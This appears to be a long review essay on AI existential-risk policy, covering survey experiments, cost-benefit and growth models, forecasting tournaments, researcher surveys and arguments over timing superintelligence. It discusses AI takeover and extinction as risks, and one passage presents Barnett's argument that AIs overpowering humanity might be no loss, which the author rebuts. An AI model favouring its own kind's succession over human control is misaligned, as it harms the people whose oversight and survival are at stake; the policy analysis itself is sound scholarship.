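| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
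| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously but did not consistently make them care less about present harms. Participants still rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones. In February they even became somewhat more worried about immediate risks. This fits the claim in the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that one fear about AI tends to reinforce another.

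The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction. If real, it would be evidence of distraction, but the June experiment didn't reproduce it, and that experiment's published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop that large. The paper's title is still a little too strong. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

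These ratings also can't settle the argument about scarce resources. A participant can give both kinds of risk a high rating, but foundations and committees have to divide limited money and time between them. The participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas companies and campaigners can lobby for years. To find out whether talk of extinction has displaced other work, researchers would need to track grants, meetings with lobbyists and parliamentary time, and estimate what would have happened without that talk.

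Talking about present harms may also help campaigners engage the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, but that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction warnings have probably drawn little public attention away from other issues. The warnings are more likely to have diverted donors and officials, whom the experiments didn't study.

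### AlgorithmWatch's case for accountability

Civil-society groups have concentrated on those donors and officials. Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025) for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems. Their position paper cites an estimate that Open Philanthropy had put $336 million into AI safety, and reports that a fellowship Open Philanthropy funded placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show what the fellow advised or which other issues got less attention as a result.

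Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but reject longtermist reasoning as a guide to policy. They first object that it treats AGI as inevitable, so that governments ask how to align it instead of whether anyone should build it. This is a fair criticism of many company executives but a strange one to make of Yudkowsky, whom they cite as a pessimistic example. His demand that everyone stop makes sense only if people can stop. Their description of AGI as speculative is also less convincing now, given what AI systems have since achieved in mathematics and programming.

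Their second objection is to false precision. A survey of experts collects opinions, and putting those opinions into a formula makes them look like measurements. Müller and Spielkamp also question which dangers get into the formula. Human rights violations might weaken democracy, a weak democracy might fail to cooperate with others, and that failure might leave everyone unable to handle a real threat to survival. They suspect that longtermists underrate this path because it has more steps and is harder to model than a machine that escapes control, but they acknowledge that confirming this would require research.

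The third objection is that a calculation can look neutral while favouring one kind of ethics. Lives are easier to count than dignity or justice, so the calculation gives them the most weight. Müller and Spielkamp think this makes cooperation between the two camps impossible, because one framework is "designed to override the other". They are right about simple expected-value maximisation, but they exaggerate when they extend the claim to longtermism in general, because longtermists can treat rights as near-absolute constraints and so accept that some things can't be outweighed.

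AlgorithmWatch's alternative starts from rights and the people a system affects. The organization develops assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, with contributions from a range of people, and investigates particular harms, including election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, discrimination by algorithms, and the working conditions of people who train AI. Much of this would be worth doing whatever the risk of extinction. But an assessment of a system's present effects could miss a danger that appears only in a more capable successor, so governments would need other methods to detect such dangers. Longtermists also have their own reason to support the work, because rights violations could lead to a failure of cooperation, and enforcing any agreement on superintelligence would require institutions that people trust.

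## 2023 to 2026: cost-benefit analysis and the reliability of risk estimates

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on making roads, factories and drinking water safer. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They conclude that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes from all three, even if it counts only the citizens now alive. A government can therefore support this spending without accepting utilitarianism or caring about people who don't exist yet.

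### The price of a small risk

Cost-benefit analysis uses the value of a statistical life, the sum a government assigns to preventing one expected death. Economists infer it from what people pay to reduce small risks. Suppose 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 in wages for a job that lowers their risk of dying by one in 10,000. Together they give up $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, in a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

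The United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million per life, lowering the chance that a catastrophe kills them all by 0.1 percentage points is worth

$$340{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times \$10\text{ million} = \$3.4\text{ trillion}$$

or $10,000 per person. The sum leaves out Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future lives, and it also leaves out everyone in other countries.

Shulman and Thornley choose less favourable inputs. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, which gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. They take the lowest official value for a life, and they assume that the government pays everything at the start but gets the benefit only ten years later, discounted at 7% a year. With their population figure of 330 million, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is then worth

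$$\frac{0.001 \times \tfrac{5}{9} \times 330{,}000{,}000 \times \$7\text{ million}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$650\text{ billion}$$

The measures they recommend would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. These measures include vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and AI safety research. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even if the government ignores citizens not yet born.

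The 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit the available evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand. They put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, mainly using Ord's estimates, so the package would have to remove roughly a twentieth of it to achieve that cut. On their cautious inputs, it would fail a cost-benefit test if it removed less than about a thirtieth. On the inputs they consider more realistic, which include a cut of 0.5 percentage points, its benefits are worth more than $20 for every dollar spent.

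This result provides fairly little information about AI alone. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest goes to biological threats. Shulman and Thornley also call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three, because nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already exist.

### When everyone dies at once

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, such as one in 10,000, and applying that value to large risks gives strange results. At $10 million per life, a person should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death and $1 million to avoid a 10% risk, which is more than most people own. Across the whole US population, preventing certain extinction would be worth $3,400 trillion, which is over a hundred times what the country produces in a year and more than any government could spend. The amount people pay per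 unit of risk has to fall at some point as the risk grows, because they run out of money.

That limit applies to what people would pay to escape a danger. If a company wants to impose one, it seems fairer to ask how much money people would demand to accept it. That amount has no such limit, since hardly anyone would accept certain death for any sum. An economist who uses this measure instead could get a much larger figure for the same AI system.

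The method also gives the same value to preventing 340,000 scattered deaths for certain as to removing a 0.1% chance that all 340 million Americans die together. Wage studies measure how much extra pay workers want for risking their own deaths in a world where their families and everything else they care about would carry on without them. If everyone dies, nobody is left to inherit their savings or finish their work. Most people would probably pay more to avoid that, though there is no good evidence about how much more. Shulman and Thornley suggest a similar but smaller adjustment. Some official guidance recommends a higher value for preventing cancer deaths than accidental deaths because cancer is a worse way to die, and they think deaths from nuclear winter and engineered plagues should also get a higher value for this reason.

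Counting years of life instead of lives doesn't clearly solve the problem. At $100,000 per healthy year, Shulman and Thornley value the risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points at about $412 billion, just above the cost of their package. At $50,000, a figure American analysts often use for medical treatments, the package would fail the cost-benefit test on the cautious inputs, although Shulman and Thornley believe many of the individual measures would still pass.

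### Jones's comparison with Covid

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) compares AI risk with the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones also values a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% mortality risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, that could justify spending around 5% of GDP a year.

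Those figures are for removing the whole risk, which spending might not do. In Jones's model, society gives up some consumption now to raise its chance of surviving to consume later. The best amount to spend therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much spending can reduce that likelihood. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no value.

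The recommended budget varies widely with the assumptions. *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment blog's summary of the paper, describes a case in which spending can halve the risk over ten years and the best budget is about four times what the US government spends on defence. If the risk is half as large, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP a year. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, it is 5.9%. Valuing the lives of children and grandchildren raises it to 29.5%.

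Jones conceded that the question "at first struck me as too open-ended" for standard economics, as DT Next reported. The least certain input is probably how well the spending works. During the pandemic, governments could watch infections rise and fall and adjust their measures, but nobody has comparable evidence that any sum would halve the risk from superintelligence. One percent of US GDP is around $300 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley put spending on preventing AI catastrophes at under $100 million a year. Finding useful work for three thousand times as much money would take a long time. Some of it could go to ordinary biodefence, because Jones counts people who misuse AI among the dangers, for instance by designing a lethal virus that takes three weeks to cause symptoms.

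### Why not ask governments for more?

Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists against treating all this as a first step towards more demanding policies. If a government treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad, it would have reason to pay researchers high salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small existential risk. It might also build sealed underground colonies whose residents would train to restart civilisation. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Shulman and Thornley think that no democratic government could adopt such a policy and stay in office, and that there are moral objections to imposing it even if one could.

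They also argue that this sacrifice would add little safety, because the best measures already pass the ordinary cost-benefit test and many of the others overlap. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, so the combined risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would therefore reduce the combined risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only a further quarter of a point.

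Citizens who care about future generations can still pay to protect them. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors might rebuild after a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade people to contribute more. In one survey they cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences. But they argue that longtermists should commit not to lobby, even in private, for more than the cost-benefit test and citizens' willingness to contribute would support.

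The democratic argument is a good reason not to impose longtermist policies on people who reject them, but it seems too strict as a limit on what anyone may propose. Voters often support spending on wilderness, monuments or space exploration without asking for a cost-benefit analysis, and a government that protected humanity's future because voters wanted it to wouldn't be overriding them. Shulman and Thornley would presumably count such support as willingness to pay, so part of this disagreement is about measurement.

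The claim that longtermists would lose little by stopping there is harder to accept for AI, because halting the development of superintelligence might remove a danger that safety research barely reduces, whereas two defences against the same pathogen overlap. A halt might also be very expensive. If lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion, a halt that cost Americans $5 trillion would pass the cost-benefit test only if it lowered the risk by at least about 0.15 points. A total utilitarian would accept it for a far smaller reduction, so the two approaches could easily disagree about a halt.

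### The case against using the probabilities

All of these budgets depend on an estimated probability of an event that nobody has observed. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this makes the estimates unfit for setting policy, and that guesses about extinction gain false authority when people turn them into numbers. They accept that evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late. But they say that governments have to set priorities, and that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, which could also end humanity.

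Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of AI-caused extinction lack the usual justifications. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of similar drivers, but AI-caused extinction has no reference class, or set of similar past cases. Researchers also have no tested theory, comparable to the physics behind asteroid forecasts, of how superintelligent systems will behave. Yudkowsky had made the same comparison, but he took it as a reason to worry more.

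That leaves personal judgement. People trust good forecasters because of their records, but a record on elections or wars may not carry over to extinction. Forecasters also can't build up a record on very rare events in a reasonable time. Suppose two forecasters assess the same 100 unrelated dangers, and one gives each danger a 1% chance of happening while the other gives it 0.1%. If the first is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, and if the second is right, the chance is 90%. An uneventful record would therefore only mildly favour the second forecaster, despite the tenfold difference in their estimates. Extinction could happen only once, and no one would be left to score the forecasts if it did.

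*P(doom)* is the common name for a person's estimated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It acknowledges that nobody can find the objective probability, partly because people mean different things by "doom", but still treats expert estimates as useful for setting priorities.

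The dispute over the size of the risk is mostly empirical rather than ethical. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and largely agreed about current technology, but they disagreed about how quickly AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can bear on both questions, so risk estimates could become more reliable, at least in principle.

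### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates by having people debate their forecasts. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts in AI and other fields and 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and revised their answers, with rewards for persuading others. The table gives the median final forecasts for the period up to 2100. The experts' column includes only specialists in the subject of each question.

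| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Months of discussion did little to bring the groups closer to agreement. Neither group is a safe guide, despite the superforecasters' records and the experts' knowledge of the subject. People who fear AI are more likely to choose a career studying its risks, so the experts' concern may partly explain why they became experts. The superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a year or two.

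Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, since someone can predict capabilities well and still misjudge what a capable system would do. But to the extent that superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction risk because they expected slow progress, they should now raise those estimates.

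### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has been asking AI researchers about these questions since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, reports the project's 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, over half gave at least a 10% probability to AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He adds that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority and that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. Their lack of company ties makes it hard to dismiss the result as corporate hype.

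The answers are hard to use in a cost-benefit analysis because the question covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment. A respondent who says 10% might mean a 2% chance that everyone dies and an 8% chance that people live on under machines they can't control. The value of a statistical life covers only the deaths. Permanent disempowerment might be nearly as bad, but its monetary value can't be estimated from wage studies.

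The risk estimate also depends on which average an analyst uses. The previous survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents in October 2023. Of these, 1,321 answered the question about extinction or disempowerment that set no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%, so an analyst who used the mean would put the risk more than three times as high as one who used the median.

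Other respondents answered a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question, even though the broader question includes these cases and so can't have a lower probability. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Researchers' answers about timing varied even more with the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that their median dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question described machines that could do people's tasks or the full automation of labour.

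About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part in the survey. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that those who weren't worried had ignored the invitation. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias by comparing response rates between groups, but this can't directly show what the people who never answered think. Self-selection can have large effects. When organisers asked the audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk an adapted version of the extinction question, the median answer before the event was about 50%.

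Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a further objection, that asking people for a probability of extinction encourages them to treat it as a serious possibility. That may be true, but it's hard to see how to find out whether people take extinction seriously without asking them. The surveys are reasonable evidence that concern is common among AI researchers, but poor evidence that the true probability is 5% rather than 1% or 20%. A newer survey avoids the problem by asking about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

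### How much does the number matter?

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid estimating. If it declines to spend $10 billion on AI safety, it acts as though the benefits would be worth less than that, even if no official writes down a probability. It can also calculate how much a policy would have to reduce risk to justify its cost, and then judge whether a reduction that large is believable.

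Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% comes to about 0.05% per decade, and the experts' 3% comes to about 0.4%. The table values each life at $10 million, counts 340 million Americans, and applies no discounting.

| Spending over a decade | Cut in risk needed to break even | As a share of the superforecasters' risk | As a share of the experts' risk |
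|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.0003 points | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| $3 trillion (1% of GDP a year) | 0.09 points | More than all of it | 23% |

The smaller budget looks worthwhile on either group's estimate, as long as the work isn't useless or harmful. The larger one can't be worth its cost on the superforecasters' estimate, because even eliminating the risk wouldn't justify the spending. On the experts' estimate, it would have to prevent nearly a quarter of all AI extinctions, which is possible but far from obvious. Jones, who argues for spending 1% of GDP or more, starts from a risk of about 1% per decade, twenty times the superforecasters' figure. These comparisons ignore smaller disasters and deaths abroad, and they would change if most of the danger fell in the next few years.

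Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the first row. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. They oppose using a P(doom) to justify severe restrictions on AI, which they think are unnecessary and could make an existential catastrophe more likely. The claim that restrictions could raise the risk is also a forecast about an event with no precedent, so it deserves the same doubt as the forecasts they criticise.

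### Licensing a frontier training run

A regulator might have to decide whether to license a company to train a model more capable than any that exists. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the model would bring Americans benefits worth $100 billion, and that six months of extra testing and security work would cost $5 billion in delayed benefits. The regulator can grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it after the extra work.

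A regulator who maximises expected value for living Americans would compare the benefits with the value of their lives, which is $3,400 trillion by the official method. Refusing the licence is better than granting it at once if training the model adds more than one in 34,000 to the chance that everyone dies. If the model will be trained anyway, the six-month condition is worthwhile if it reduces that chance by more than one in 680,000. If the added risk is one in 1,000, the regulator should refuse unless the extra work removes nearly all of it. If it is one in 100,000, the regulator should grant the licence, and the condition is worthwhile if it removes at least 15% of the risk. The method gives a clear answer for each probability, but no one can currently tell these two cases apart with much confidence. The regulator also has to count only the *added* risk, and refusing might prevent very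 little if a rival abroad would train a similar model a few months later.

A total utilitarian who counts $10^{16}$ future lives would accept far less risk. The benefits are worth 10,000 statistical lives, so an added extinction risk of one in a trillion would be enough to justify refusing approval, unless the model also reduced some other existential risk. A regulator who used that threshold would be basing a public decision on the kind of tiny probability that makes fanaticism controversial, and would probably never approve anything.

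The precautionary approach requires the company to show that a model is safe enough before training it. This suits cases where the company knows most about the system and everyone else bears the risk, and the regulator doesn't have to estimate a probability. Somebody still has to decide what counts as safe enough. If any risk above zero justifies action, no company could qualify. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because refusal carries dangers too. A rejected model might have found a vaccine or exposed weaknesses in the power grid. Under a weaker version, the regulator could ask for specific evidence, such as proof that the model is hard to steal and that its operators can shut it down.

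Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, an approach that assumes some systems will fail or be obtained by people who misuse them, whatever the regulator decides. The government would let the training go ahead and concentrate on limiting the damage, by repairing vulnerable software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and requiring companies to report incidents. Much of this also protects against human criminals, so the case for it doesn't depend on a good estimate of the chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that licensing would leave a few companies in control of AI, and that their failures would then affect everybody. The weakness of resilience is that it relies on people being able to recover from the first serious failure, which LeCun expects but Yampolskiy denies.

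The six-month condition is the easiest option to defend. It passes the expected-value test even for quite small risks, produces the evidence that the weaker precautionary rule requires, and gives supporters of resilience time to repair the software the model might attack. Refusal is much more contentious. To justify it on these numbers, a regulator would need to believe that the model adds more than one in 34,000 to the risk of extinction, and neither surveys nor tournaments can establish or rule out an increase of that size for a particular training run.

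## 2024 to 2026: arguments for building superintelligence soon

A regulator who delays a powerful AI system also delays its benefits, which might include life-saving medicines. Since 2024, several writers have estimated that loss with the same methods others use to argue for caution. In some of their calculations, getting superintelligence sooner is worth a considerable risk of extinction.

### How much risk is growth worth?

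The economist Charles Jones, whose later paper compared AI risk with the pandemic, asked when society should keep using advanced AI and when it should stop. He published the work as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), and the figures here come from the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the tradeoff. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

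$$\delta \times v < g$$

where $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ is the growth rate, and $v$ is the value of a year of life as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. In the United States $v$ is about 6, since economists value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. The left side is therefore 0.06 and the right side 0.10, so society should go ahead. As in Aschenbrenner's model, survival matters more to people as they get richer, so $v$ rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

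How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, which economists measure with a parameter called $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| $\gamma$ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
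| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side starts at 0.12 and society shouldn't begin at all, whatever $\gamma$ is.

The results for $\gamma = 2$ are cautious because wellbeing then has a ceiling. If an average American year is now worth 6 units, no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. In a fuller version of the model, even an AI that immediately delivered infinite consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of only 7%. When $\gamma$ is 1, there is no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a $\gamma$ above 1.

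Jones also expects the poor to be more willing to gamble than the rich, because people who consume very little gain more from growth.

### Longer lives raise the acceptable risk

Jones then supposes that AI also halves the death rate, so people live 200 years instead of 100. With $\gamma$ at 2 and growth at 10%, the acceptable one-off risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra consumption has diminishing returns, but a lower chance of dying from disease offsets a higher chance of dying from AI one for one.

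Caring about future generations can raise the acceptable risk even further. Jones gives an example in which the same number of people are born each year forever. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, so a total utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for this. Jones compares using AI now with never using it, so the example doesn't contradict Bostrom's 2003 conclusion that safety matters far more than speed. If a century of safety work could make the same longer lives possible at much lower risk, waiting would lose a total utilitarian only one century of them.

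Jones acknowledges that delay may be better while people can still lower the risk. He also notes that in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* so that society could make AI safer by pausing. Houlden later found an error in the code for choosing the best pause, and with the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

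### Would an AI takeover destroy the future?

In a 2025 post on an effective altruism forum, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett criticised the usual argument for delay, which says that extinction would destroy a vast future, so even a small reduction in risk is worth a long wait. Barnett replied that this reasoning does not obviously apply to AI. An asteroid that wiped out complex life would leave no civilisation behind, but AIs that killed or overpowered humanity might settle the galaxy themselves. If those AIs had experiences or preferences that matter morally, an impartial utilitarian would have to count their lives too. Barnett concluded that most people who make the argument are relying on an unstated preference for the human species.

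Barnett still thought that a takeover would be terrible for the people alive at the time. But if only those people count, a pause could also lead to many deaths. If the risk of extinction is 2% and a ten-year pause would halve it, the pause prevents about 80 million expected deaths from AI, while about 680 million people die of other causes. Barnett assumes that faster medical progress would have saved them. On these numbers, a pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts.

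One commenter objected that nobody has shown an AI civilisation would be anywhere near as valuable as a human one. Barnett answered that it could also be far more valuable. That answer is not enough to support his case. On Bostrom's 2003 assumptions, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. If there is an even chance that the AIs would feel nothing, and they would otherwise do as well as humans, preventing a takeover saves half the expected value of the future. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point is then worth a delay of 5 million years. Even if the AI civilisation were 99% as good as ours, the same reduction would be worth a delay of 100,000 years.

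On these terms, a ten-year pause would be a mistake only if the AI civilisation were almost exactly as good as a human one, or better. If it were better, a total utilitarian would have reason to welcome the takeover, as some advocates of AI successors do. Barnett is right that the case for delay needs a premise about what AIs would do with the future, and that people often leave it out. But a total utilitarian needs only a fairly weak premise of this kind to support delay.

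Other commenters rejected the impartial standpoint. They care about human values and expect their descendants to share more of those values than an AI would. Barnett compared an AI takeover with the turnover of generations, in which everyone also dies and others take their place. The comparison leaves out that children don't usually kill their parents, and that parents usually choose to have children.

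A commenter agreed that pausing is bad on utilitarian grounds if future lives count for nothing and a pause lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but he expected a larger reduction. He also said that people in their mid-twenties, like him, have little to fear from waiting. Barnett replied that a typical 25-year-old American man has a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, and asked whether the commenter had any elderly relatives.

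### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines in much more detail what people alive today stand to gain and lose. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

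His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeds, he assumes everyone will face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has probability $x$ of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

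$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. At 97%, a person has a 3% chance of 1,400 years, or 42 years on average. If success would extend life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit falls to 33%.

The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. A reader in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only billionaires did. If a tenth of the population lived for 1,400 years and everyone else for the usual 40, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the limit would fall to 77%. If only one person in a hundred benefited, the limit would be about 25%.

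### How long to wait

The choice isn't really between now and never, because safety research could make a later launch less dangerous. Bostrom supposes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year and looks for the launch date that gives people the longest expected lives. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by about 5 percentage points. But Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, and half of them would have survived the launch and got the longer life, so the year costs only about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly better. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and with $r$ as the rate at which safety improves, the two balance when

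$$\text{risk} = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

Here $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and $m_1$ the rate after it. The table shows what this implies for several rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
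| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the optimal wait is short if safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. If safety hardly improves at all, launching can be optimal even at terrible odds.

The death rate in this model is too high for the next few decades. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by assuming a constant death rate and an average of 40 remaining years of life, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Most people now alive will die several decades from now, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model assumes. If we use 1% a year, to allow for people ageing while they wait, the best time to launch under his formula is when the risk falls to 8% instead of 19%. With a starting risk of 20% that falls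 by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to more than eight years, without any change to his ethics.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then varies what people value. If they discount future years at 3%, the centuries they might gain count for much less, and the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, people have more reason to hurry. Making it a thousand times better adds little to that reason, because almost all that matters at that point is surviving to enjoy it.

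He also allows for people valuing extra years less as their lives get longer. For example, few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. But he takes a fairly mild degree of caution from health economics. Ignoring discounting, someone that cautious would accept the flip if winning multiplied their remaining years by about 2.6.

The next table starts from a 50% risk and adds these assumptions one at a time.

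| Assumptions | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if it falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | None |
| With a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life afterwards is twice as good | 6.7 years | None |
| And people are mildly risk-averse | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The best date is fairly stable when safety research makes steady progress, but it changes enormously when progress is slow. Using the model therefore requires knowing how quickly the research is reducing the risk, and nobody has a good measure of that.

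Bostrom considers a stronger form of diminishing returns, in which living much beyond about 70 adds little value, and which would make the best delays significantly longer. He rejects it because he thinks old age seems unappealing mainly due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

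Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch of superintelligence, because the old and the sick have less time to wait and the poor have less to lose.

### Hurry first, then pause

Bostrom advises moving quickly to build a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then slowly to deploy it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects safety research to go fastest between those two steps, because developers can test the real system and use it to help with the research. In his main scenarios, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months after developers have such a system, then at 25% for a year, and then much more slowly.

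Suppose the extinction risk from launching superintelligence is 50% today, the system is five years away, and research before then lowers the risk by 5% a year. If the developers can't change when it arrives, their best choice under the model is to pause for 1.3 years before launching, by which time the risk will have fallen to about 20%. If they could have the system immediately, their best choice would be to take it, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. They would accept about six extra percentage points of extinction risk to get the benefits five years earlier.

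This advice depends on the pause, because developers who rushed to build the system and launched it immediately would face the full 50% risk. Bostrom suggests that a leading company could use up its lead on safety work, but he says the current lead is only a few months, so a pause of more than a year would probably need rivals to cooperate. Developers who hurry because they are racing will find it hard to stop at the point where, in his model, stopping matters most.

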